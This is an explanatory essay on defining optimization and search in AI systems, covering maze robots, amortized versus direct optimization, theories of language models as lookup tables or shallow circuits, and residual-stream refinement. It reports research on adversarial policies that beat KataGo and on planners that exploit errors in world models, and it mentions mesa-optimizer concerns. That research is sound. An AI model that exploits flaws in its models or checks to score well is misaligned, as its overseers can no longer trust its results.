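A robot stands in a maze with a wall on its right. It has no map, and its sensors detect only whether there is a wall to its right, ahead and to its left. At each square it turns right if it can. Otherwise it goes straight on, or turns left if the way ahead is blocked, and it turns back only at a dead end. The sensors can give eight combinations of readings, so the rule fits into a table of eight two-bit entries. This table takes 16 bits, a third of the size of the first robot's table.

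If the walls of the maze are all connected and there is a way out, this robot will find it, however large the maze is. Connected walls form one continuous surface that includes the outside of the maze, so the robot eventually goes through the exit by keeping its right side against that surface. If someone moves the robot, it will still get out as long as they put it down with a wall on its right.

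Someone who tested the robot on thousands of mazes could rightly conclude that its program was too small to store them, but would be wrong to conclude that it searched internally. The robot explores the maze by driving around, which is control rather than selection in Demski's terms. It never represents two routes and compares them, and it doesn't represent the exit.

With this rule, the robot may drive into many dead ends and take a far longer route than necessary. If someone puts it down beside a block detached from the other walls, it circles the block forever, whereas a robot with a map and a search program would leave. The 16 bits are enough only because the rule exploits a regularity in connected walls.

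### Amortized and direct optimization

Training a network usually produces an amortized optimizer rather than a full table or a rule as tidy as the wall follower's. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, borrowed the distinction between direct and amortized optimization from statistics. Unlike the search robot, which is a direct optimizer, an amortized optimizer learns in advance from many situations and their solutions. Collecting the solutions and learning from them takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

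For a policy that chooses an action a in a situation s, the two can be written in a simplified form:

Direct: a(s) = argmax over a of U(s, a)

Amortized: φ\* = argmin over φ of Σ L(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ), and then a(s) = f_φ\*(s)

U measures how good an action's result would be. In the second line, f_φ is a network with parameters φ, the pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) are training situations with good actions for them, and L is the penalty when the network's action differs from the good one. Both lines contain an optimization, which the direct optimizer repeats for every situation and the amortized optimizer performs during training, so that afterwards it only has to run the network.

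The search robot could supply the training data for such a network, a process called distillation. A programmer would generate random walls, starts and goals, record the search robot's move in each case, and train the network to predict the moves. Even a million examples would cover only about one in 660 million possible situations. To do well on the rest, the network has to learn regularities from the examples, such as "move towards the goal unless a wall is in the way", rather than store them. Networks trained on large numbers of solved positions can play strong chess in this way, without explicit search.

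Often there is no searcher for a policy to copy. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of worked solutions, adjusting the policy based on the rewards that past actions earned. According to Millidge, the resulting policy repeats and generalizes the kinds of behavior that were rewarded during training.

Many of the best game-playing systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo uses a learned policy to pick out promising moves for its search, and a learned value function to estimate how good a position is, so that the search doesn't have to play every line out to the end. Search can also improve the policy by producing better examples for it to learn from, as Beren Millidge's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation” points out. Millidge thought that people also combine the two, acting mostly on learned habits in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

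### Where amortized policies fail

An amortized policy is only as good as its generalization from the training data. Suppose the distilled network was trained only on maps with few walls, where heading for the goal nearly always works. On a map with many walls, it might drive into a dead end, back out and drive in again. More computing time won't change the network's answer, whereas a direct optimizer can use that time to look further ahead. Millidge also expected amortized policies to need far more data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but a policy that learns from examples needs millions of games to learn from.

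Imitation is also limited because a better imitator gets closer to its data, but not necessarily to the truth. Millidge gave the example of a language model trained on the internet of 2022 and asked for a textbook from 2100. The better the model predicts text, the more closely its textbook will resemble what people in 2022 would have made up. This argument is persuasive for pure imitation, but less so for training with rewards, which can favor answers that nobody had written before, or for systems that use extra computation to generate new examples for themselves.

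Millidge inferred that amortized systems are probably safer, because their behavior should stay close to what they did in training, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behavior without limit. This inference calls for some caution, because a policy that doesn't search can still generalize a long way, depending on which regularity it has learned. If training on mazes of 20 squares produced the wall follower's rule, the policy would also work in mazes of 20 million. In Millidge's terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that training might also produce a direct optimizer inside the network.

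### Selected and predictive optimization

The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* draws a related distinction between behavior guided by predictions about an outcome and behavior selected because it led to that outcome. A hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work. A population of bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without predicting anything, because the drug kills the less resistant bacteria. Dog breeding combines the two, since breeders have a result in mind but work through selection.

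According to the essay, people who mistake selection for prediction make three errors. They expect the behavior to carry over to new situations better than it does, they see intentions where there are none, and they underestimate how much optimization took place because they can't see any computation. The table robot can lead people to make all three. It appears to intend to reach the corner, and its 48 bits don't show how much work went into finding them.

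But the distinction between predictive and selective optimizers doesn't exactly match the one between direct and amortized optimization, because a footnote in the essay also counts behavior as predictive if a predicting entity designed it. The robot is therefore a predictive optimizer if a programmer planned its table on paper, but a selective one if trial and error produced the same 24 entries, even though it will fail in the same places either way. A system's behavior in a new situation depends on what is inside it at that point, so its history is at best indirect evidence of what it will do.

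One reader also objected that gradient descent isn't selection, because it has no population of candidates in which some die out. Others replied that gradient descent in effect chooses among all the possible small steps, and that natural selection is just as short-sighted. The answer makes little difference for a stored policy, because the optimizing happens before the policy runs either way.

### Are language models large tables?

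In 2026, several people argued that language models are closer to lookup tables than their abilities suggest. Cunningham (2026), in the draft essay *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict failure better for models than for people. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly changed rules. A person who plays chess might be only somewhat worse at chmess, but Cunningham expects a typical model to be far worse.

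According to the theory, models can succeed at rare tasks that break down into common ones. For example, few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is an ordinary question. The theory also suggests that models fail more often at long tasks because a long task is more likely to include a rare step.

Unless someone defines "sufficiently similar" in advance, they can explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar. Even the solution to an unsolved problem might consist entirely of familiar steps. A table in Harwood's sense doesn't use similarity, since it works only for inputs that have an entry. Harwood points out that there are more possible sentences than a language model could store. With Block's arbitrary figure of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, a model with a trillion parameters would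 have to store a thousand entries per parameter. Cunningham's theory is therefore better understood as a claim that models generalize over short distances.

Another account from early 2026 gives a more specific mechanism to explain why models had become very capable without seeming to pursue goals as relentlessly as people had once expected of such systems. In this account, a model contains an enormous number of shallow circuits, small pieces of computation with few successive steps, which share the same neurons. A quick and equally shallow process picks the circuits that suit the current text, and the output of one circuit can serve as the input of another. If so, most of the optimization would have taken place in training, and developers might make a model safe by finding and weakening the bad circuits. The account includes the caveat that more capable models might still turn out to be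 relentless optimizers.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) had already suggested that models consist of heuristics, meaning simple, local functions learned from the training data, such as a small lookup or a bit of arithmetic.

Some experiments from before 2025 fit this picture. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compared models with rules that predict the next token from how often short sequences of tokens occurred in the training data. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the rules matched up to 79% of the models' top predictions. But the experimenters chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model predicted, and they call the result a description, not an explanation. It can't be used to predict which rule a model will follow, and the interesting computation could be in the choice between rules.

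A little evidence suggests how such a choice might work. A commenter on *Rotations in Superposition* pointed to findings that models have internal signals for whether they recognize a name, and that these signals control whether they look up facts about it. In GPT-2 Small, an early model, a single neuron in the first layer recognizes the name, while the lookup it controls is presumably much more complicated. At least for this one task, the findings match the shallow-circuits account, which predicts a simple switch in front of a complicated process.

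Student researchers examined the internal activity of OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag Of Heuristics* (2024) reports that this activity encodes the state of the board, but not as one coherent model. A network can therefore represent the state of its environment even if it consists largely of separate rules.

Other results suggest that models do more than memorize. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an earlier essay, cites evidence that small networks trained on binary addition and on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, learned fully general algorithms. This is compatible with the shallow-circuits account, because the network for modular addition may have had only one layer, so its algorithm could be both general and shallow, like the wall follower's rule.

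*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) set out tests of whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behavior, is confined to a small part of the model, and contains nothing unnecessary. The paper applied them to six circuits that other researchers had described. Such tests can show that a circuit is responsible for a behavior, but a circuit could pass them whether it stores a fact, applies a general rule or runs a small search.

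The most damaging reply to the shallow-circuits account is that simple parts can combine into a system that searches. A single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, yet computers built from logic gates can run search programs. The account relied partly on the claim that each token a model writes carries only about ten bits to the next step. Critics answered that later steps can also read many of the model's internal states from earlier steps, which hold far more than ten bits. Models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the account's author admitted to not having worked out how this affects the argument. If a model writes down three plans, predicts the result of each and carries out the best one, it has searched, even if shallow circuits produced every word.

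## Internal search that does not produce the outcome

Suppose someone builds a wall on the 5×5 grid between the bottom right corner and the square above it, and the search robot's map doesn't show it. The robot drives four squares along the bottom row, because it goes right first when several routes are equally short. It then plans again, finds that the goal is four moves straight up, and pushes against the wall. It never updates its map, so it makes the same plan and tries the same move forever. The wall blocks only one of the 70 shortest routes, the one the robot chose.

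The robot still meets the search-based definition, because it compares routes and picks the best one by its own objective. But counting the detour around the wall, 22 of the 25 squares are at least as close to the goal as the one where the robot gets stuck, so it scores only 0.18 bits of optimization power. The robot and the grid are still an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but with a smaller basin, because the robot reaches the goal from every square except those in the bottom row.

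The table robot would get stuck in the same place, because its entry for that square is also "up". Whether a robot succeeds or fails therefore doesn't show whether it searches.

### Searching a map and searching the world

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) describes two ways to search a pile of rocks for the one whose mass is closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. The first is to compare the rocks themselves on a balance, discarding any that are heavier than the reference and keeping the heaviest of the rest. Wentworth calls this search in territory. The second, search in map, is to weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers.

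A spreadsheet of rock masses is useful because it can answer other questions too, such as which rock is lightest. But it also adds sources of error, since the scale might drift or the file might become corrupted. A map can also leave out what matters. A commenter noted that a list of masses doesn't help if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock. The grid robot's map is false because it leaves out one wall.

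Even if a spreadsheet describes a set of rocks accurately and a program searches it without error, the search only identifies a row. Someone still has to find the rock that the row describes, which may be difficult if the rocks are not labeled. Similarly, a grid robot with an accurate map and disconnected motors works out a correct route but cannot follow it.

An equation solver's objective is about something inside the computer. When a program that finds the square root of two reaches 1.41421, it has achieved its objective, even if the computer has no screen. Its search succeeds without bringing about any particular state of the outside world.

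A search can also be too shallow or too narrow. Suppose a robot in the middle square has walls above it and to its right, both marked on its map. It looks two moves ahead, measures its distance to the goal as if there were no walls, and moves only if it can get closer. Its first move has to be left or down, which takes it one square farther away, and its second can at best return it to its original distance, so the robot never moves. If it looked three moves ahead, it would find a way around.

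Many systems combine the two kinds of search. One commenter described a missile that follows GPS to the right area and then uses sensors to find its target. If the robot whose map is missing a wall could add the wall after first bumping into it, it would reach the goal in six more moves.

### Planners that exploit errors in their models

Some AI systems plan with a world model, a network trained to predict what each action will do. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, warns that optimization algorithms will naturally exploit a model's inaccuracies. If the model wrongly predicts that some plan will work very well, a thorough search is likely to find that plan.

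A world model learns to predict the next state, but people use it to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues studied this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. When they tested the models on data from the whole range of possible states, more accurate models did not clearly earn more reward.

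They then took a model of the cart with which the planner had earned a reward of 176 and changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do badly. The reward fell to 98, although the planner and its objective stayed the same. The model's predictions on its test data became slightly more accurate, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss errors that ruin a plan.

A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it are often uncorrelated. One reason, given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that a model with limited capacity that learns from images may improve its average accuracy most by predicting the background, and neglect a small moving object that matters for control. A less accurate model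 can also be good enough. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an 8.15-fold difference in prediction error between models made no statistically detectable difference to planning.

More planning can make the results worse. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on published world models. In one task, Wall, the planner has to get through a door between two rooms. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences based on those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from each round in the simulator, without letting the planner correct it along the way.

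After 11 rounds, 56% of the plans reached the goal. After 30 rounds, the planner's usual number, only 39% did, although the predicted cost had kept falling. After 60 rounds, 28% did. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in its 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. In one example, the model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall.

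The size of this failure varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

On Wall, the plans exploited errors in the training data, where the recorded positions did not match the images. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected data, success rose to 82%. They also raised success to 76% without changing the model, by adding a small network that inferred actions from the predicted states and penalizing plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This is evidence that the failures came from the model's errors rather than from too short a search.

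*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem exactly. Let J_T(π) be the expected reward of policy π if the world behaves as model T predicts. Models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

On the grid robot's map T, driving straight up from the bottom right corner is better than the detour because it takes four moves instead of six. On the real grid T′, only the detour reaches the goal.

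The paper proves that when all policies are allowed, including those that change from one step to the next, any two models are exploitable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them makes all policies equally good. But the proof doesn't show that a planner will choose a misranked policy or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a system can avoid exploitation, under a looser definition of the term.

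Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when a planner had to swing up a simulated two-part pendulum. The paper suggests the differences were small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and planned again at every step. Another remedy, from *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), is to keep training the model on what happens when a system carries out its plans. This is a version of letting the grid robot add the wall to its map.

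### Go programs that search and still lose

Go programs have the rules of the game built in, so they can predict exactly how each move changes the board. Like AlphaGo, the superhuman Go program KataGo uses a neural network to guide its tree search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs can beat the adversary because it only exploits a weakness in KataGo and doesn't play Go well.

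KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A Go expert on the research team also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

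Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network. All three still lost many games to newly trained adversaries:

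| Defense | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The results come from several adversaries, some of which depended on KataGo doing little search. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI, the adversary with the 65% win rate won 27% at 65,536 visits. The 91% result came from a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, but most of the other attacks still used rings.

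Search might miss the danger because the network misjudges rings of stones. A group of stones survives only while it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the network learned a simple rule for passing along liberty counts that works in over 99.9% of cases. Training would then give it little reason to learn a better rule. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suspected that some attacks delay the disaster until the network can't foresee it, and that the tree search then neglects the moves that would reveal it, which would make the search too narrow as well as too shallow.

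The vision transformer also lost, so the older type of network is not the only cause, but the design can still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined both types in one network. On 24 games played by the original ring adversary, this reduced their measure of the attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But Tseng and colleagues found that protection against a known attack often fails against a new one.

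KataGo clearly searches, but its place in the table of four combinations depends on its opponents. It reliably beats people who play normally, but also reliably loses to some adversaries that those people could beat.

### A goal that would have come about anyway

A searcher can also achieve its objective without making any difference to the outcome. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise.

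Filan then imagines that he is playing Go and choosing his moves carefully to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, and will take over if Filan disappears or starts to play very badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is clearly not trying to lose. If the substitute were only as good as Filan, removing Filan would not change his side's chance of winning.

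This is a counterexample to any definition that says a system optimizes for a goal only if the goal is achieved more fully with the system than without it. Such definitions exclude some optimizers, as well as including non-optimizers like Filan's bottle cap. Optimization power has the same problem if the baseline is what would happen without the player. So does the proposal to call something an optimizer if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system, because the environment with Shin in it is already an optimizing system. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the player a score of zero if the substitute guarantees a win whatever the player does.

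Other outcome-based definitions can handle this case. A score that compares the result with a fixed list of equally likely outcomes doesn't depend on who is standing behind the player. Orseau and colleagues' test can still classify him as an agent, because the goal of winning helps predict his moves. Filan thinks Flint's definition also handles the case, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. But Flint attributes optimization to whole systems, so his definition applies to the player, Shin and the board together rather than to the player alone.

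A commenter replied that if Filan's only goal were for his side to win, failing to let Shin play would be a mistake, so perhaps he is really optimizing for winning by himself. This seems a weak reply to the original case, because Filan doesn't know Shin is there.

The commenter illustrated this difficulty with a woman who has spent her life in a room with a button. People have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. If we judge by results, she wants to destroy paintings. We could instead ask what the button would do in most of the worlds where she would have the same evidence, but the answer depends on how likely each world is. Using her own probabilities requires finding out what she believes, and using anyone else's may make her look foolish. The robot at the missing wall poses the same problem, since its behavior fits the goal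 of pushing against the wall until someone reads its map.

### Treating memory as the outcome

One could try to count every searcher as an optimizing system by treating its memory as the thing that converges. For the grid robot, the target would then be a stored plan that follows the shortest route on its map. If someone overwrites the plan with "left" while the robot is stuck, the robot plans again and restores "up". Its memory therefore converges despite the disturbance, even though the robot never reaches the goal.

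This works only for searches that keep running. A program that searches once and stops doesn't restore an overwritten answer, so it has the same problem as the one-step algebra program.

The reply also includes systems that don't search. If someone overwrites the table robot's next move, the robot looks it up again and restores it, so convergence in memory can't be used to distinguish search from lookup.

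The larger problem is that the target no longer describes the outside world. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, planning reduced the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks they studied most closely, but the plans eventually got worse in the simulator. Judged by what was in memory, those planners were converging well. This result is consistent with *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, which locates optimization in the map. But outcome-based definitions were meant to help people predict what a system will do to the world, and the contents of a false map aren't enough for that.

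## Layer-by-layer refinement in residual networks

A trained network might also converge in memory during a single forward pass, because many networks produce their output by updating a stored list of numbers at each layer. If the layers moved these numbers towards an answer, even after someone overwrote them partway through, the forward pass would resemble an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

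### The residual update

In older networks, each layer replaces its input with something new. In a residual network, each layer adds something to its input:

h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector, or list of numbers, that enters layer l, and fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer calculates from hₗ and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, keep one such vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In each layer, an attention part adds information from other tokens to the stream, and a part called an MLP adds what it calculates from each token separately.

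Gradient descent also adds a correction to its current guess. But an iterative algorithm usually applies the same rule at every step, whereas each layer of an ordinary residual network has its own parameters. An iterative algorithm can also continue until its answer is good enough, while an ordinary network always stops after its last layer.

### A square root in eight layers

Newton's rule for the square root of two replaces a guess x with (x + 2/x)/2. If x is too large, 2/x is too small, so their average is usually a better guess. Written as a residual update, each layer adds 1/x − x/2 to x. Suppose a programmer builds a network of eight such layers and gives it the input 1. The table shows the value after each layer, first without any disturbance and then when someone overwrites it with 5:

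| After layer | Undisturbed | Overwritten after layer 3 | Overwritten after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 1.4167 | 1.4167 |
| 3 | 1.41422 | 5 | 1.41422 |
| 4 | 1.41421 | 2.7 | 1.41421 |
| 5 | 1.41421 | 1.720 | 1.41421 |
| 6 | 1.41421 | 1.441 | 5 |
| 7 | 1.41421 | 1.4145 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 | 1.720 |

The network recovers from an error only if enough layers remain, whereas Flint's square-root program would have kept going. The Newton network's basin of attraction therefore shrinks from layer to layer, and after the last layer the network can't correct anything.

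The network converges without any evident search. Each layer calculates the next value from a single current value, without listing or scoring alternatives.

Training might also produce a network that only appears to converge. If the input is always 1, three layers can do this by making fixed changes regardless of what is in the stream, like the grid robot that plays back a fixed list of moves. The first layer adds 0.5, the second subtracts 0.0833 and the third subtracts 0.00245, so the values are again 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. But if someone overwrites the first value with 5, this network outputs 4.914. The two networks give the same readings after each layer unless someone disturbs the stream.

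### Refinement in image classifiers

The comparison with iterative algorithms became popular after researchers found that they could delete almost any layer from a trained residual network without much harm. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed that several successive layers work on the same features of an image, with the first making a rough estimate of each feature and the others improving it.

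They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer classifier. Its layers form small blocks, which form four stages. If the blocks in a stage all estimate the same features, the gap between a feature's value after each block and its final value should average about zero. The average gap was about zero in the first three stages, and the spread of the gaps shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the earlier estimates were too low on average.

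This is weak evidence of refinement, because random additions would pass the same test. If a value changes at random by amounts that average zero, its average gap from its final value is also zero. The size of the gap also tends to shrink, because fewer additions remain.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, looked at the direction of each block's output. Let L(h) be the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction would be if the network's final classifier read it directly from h. If the blocks make only small changes, then

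L(h_N) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂L/∂hⱼ

where h_N is the final vector, the sum runs over the blocks from i onwards, and ∂L/∂hⱼ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training reduces the final loss, so it encourages each block to add something that points against the gradient, as a step of gradient descent does.

To check this, they measured the cosine of the angle between each block's output and the gradient. A cosine of −1 means opposite directions and 0 means a right angle. In four classifiers trained on small photographs, the average cosine was negative for every block, especially the later ones. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It was much further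 from zero than chance would produce, but its size never exceeded 0.05, or an angle of about 93 degrees, so nearly all of what a layer adds is at right angles to the gradient.

The result also doesn't show that the layers calculate a gradient. The loss depends on the correct answer, which the network doesn't have when it runs. Any small addition that improves a prediction has a negative cosine with the gradient, whether an iterative algorithm or a fixed heuristic produces it. The claim that some transformers perform gradient descent on examples in their input is separate and needs other evidence.

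Jastrzębski and colleagues recognized that a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time, so they ran the last block of a trained 110-layer classifier 20 extra times. The values in the stream grew out of control until they scaled down the block's output. They also looked at borderline test images, which a small change in probability would reclassify. With scaling, accuracy on these images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 of them, and the average loss on the test images got worse.

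They also trained networks that reused one block many times. Simple reuse worked badly, partly because the numbers inside the network again grew far too large. When they let each repetition adjust the scale of its numbers separately, a 110-layer network with shared blocks misclassified 6.62% of the test images. An ordinary 110-layer network with three times as many parameters misclassified 6.13%, and an ordinary network with about as many parameters as the shared one misclassified 6.99%. The later blocks thus seem to do similar work, but replacing them with a single block reduced accuracy somewhat.

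### Reading a prediction off each layer

A language model's last step turns the residual stream after the final layer into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. It works fairly well for GPT-2 but fails for several other models, whose earlier layers seem to store information in a format that the last step can't decode.

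Belrose and colleagues' "tuned lens" adds a translator for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" trains a translator for each layer, made up of a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ, so that the prediction read from that layer matches the model's final prediction rather than the correct next token. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, these readings tended to converge smoothly on the final prediction and to become more accurate with each layer. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so neighboring layers probably use similar formats.

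A translator could extract information that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by removing the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, and found that these tended to affect the model's output as well. But the smooth readings don't show that the model would recover from a disturbance, since the network with three fixed additions also approaches its answer smoothly.

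Smooth progress isn't universal either. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. They left out its tree search and used only its policy network, which can choose a move in one forward pass. After adapting the logit lens to this network, they turned the reading from each of its 15 layers into a separate player and held a tournament. The players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, were as follows:

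| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 354 |
| 6 | 1,004 |
| 12 | 1,121 |
| 13 | 1,361 |
| 14 | 1,731 |
| All 15 | 2,264 |

Playing strength rose almost without interruption, but very unevenly. Layers 7 to 12 together added 117 points, while the last three added 1,143. The move rankings changed even less smoothly. In the early layers, they correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until the last few layers. In GPT-2, the same measure improved almost linearly. The chess network's middle layers also solved some puzzles that the full network failed.

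A later version of the study, titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines whether training had rewarded the network for dropping these solutions. The network had learned to imitate the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the dropped puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the reading from the second-to-last layer was closer to the search's result than the final output was, so the last layer had made the prediction worse by the standard used in training. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to a learned preference for safe moves, which suits ordinary games better than puzzles that call for a sacrifice.

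Unlike most language models, Leela rescales the stream after every addition. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the uneven progress comes from chess or from this design. They also didn't train a translator for each layer, so some of the late jump in strength could reflect a change of format.

### What language models do with their depth

If a language model worked like the Newton network, we might expect harder questions to need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and most of their experiments used ten school mathematics problems. They found that the layers' behaviour changed sharply around the middle of the model. In much of the first half, the layers' outputs tended to oppose what was already in the residual stream, which suggests that they were erasing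 information. Layers from the middle onwards mostly strengthened what was there and made smaller changes.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction of the next token, but it had little effect on what later layers calculated and almost no effect on the model's calculations for the tokens after that one. Logit lens readings also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the current prediction.

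But the model did not use more depth for harder problems. On multi-step reasoning questions, the depth at which layers mattered didn't increase with the number of steps. If the model had to finish one step of an arithmetic problem before starting the next, the numbers needed for later steps should have stayed relevant until later layers, but they didn't. Belrose and colleagues had found that predictions also tend to settle in later layers for examples that take longer to learn in training. These findings are compatible because an example can be hard to learn without requiring many steps.

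Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow and a deep model from the Qwen family by training linear maps from each layer of one to each layer of the other. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the shallow model resembled one halfway through the deep model. If each layer took a step of fixed size, layers with the same number would match instead. The deep model seems to divide similar work into smaller steps, rather than do the shallow model's work first and then continue.

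### Removing and swapping layers

According to Greff and colleagues, Veit and colleagues (2016) removed single layers from a 15-layer network without residual connections. Removing any one layer raised the network's error rate on a ten-class task to about 90%, which is no better than guessing. But removing a layer from a residual network usually did little damage. When Veit and colleagues shuffled layers within the stages of a 110-layer residual network, its error rate rose only gradually as they shuffled more.

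Language models are similarly robust to changes in their layers. Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Csordás and colleagues cite other work in which models still worked when layers were skipped or adjacent layers were swapped, except near the beginning and the end. In one of the cited experiments, removing half of a model's layers hardly affected its score on a multiple-choice exam but worsened its performance on mathematics.

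The Newton network would pass these tests easily. It gives the same answer to five decimal places with seven layers as with eight, and swapping identical layers changes nothing. But the network with three fixed additions also does well. The order of the additions doesn't affect their sum, and without the last layer the result is 1.4167 instead of 1.41422. Veit and colleagues interpreted a residual network as a collection of many shallow networks, not as an iterative algorithm. Robustness to missing layers therefore doesn't distinguish convergence from a sum of mostly independent contributions. A better test is whether the later layers change what they add when an earlier contribution is missing.

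In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer sometimes compensated for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and can teach it to cope with missing parts.

Compensation is evidence against the view that each layer adds a fixed amount to a sum, but it does not necessarily mean that the model is converging on an answer. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. If the disabled layer had been supporting that token, a late MLP layer would reduce the token's probability by less once that support was gone. This could offset part of the loss without anything in the model checking whether the token was right.

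### Neighboring layers that undo each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that many layers partly reverse what the previous layer just wrote to the stream. They measured the cosine between the outputs of neighboring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, it was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. Smooth refinement would make it positive if the layers added to each other's work, or near zero if they wrote about different things. Layers farther apart didn't oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, so GPT-2, which fits the smooth account best, may not be representative of newer models.

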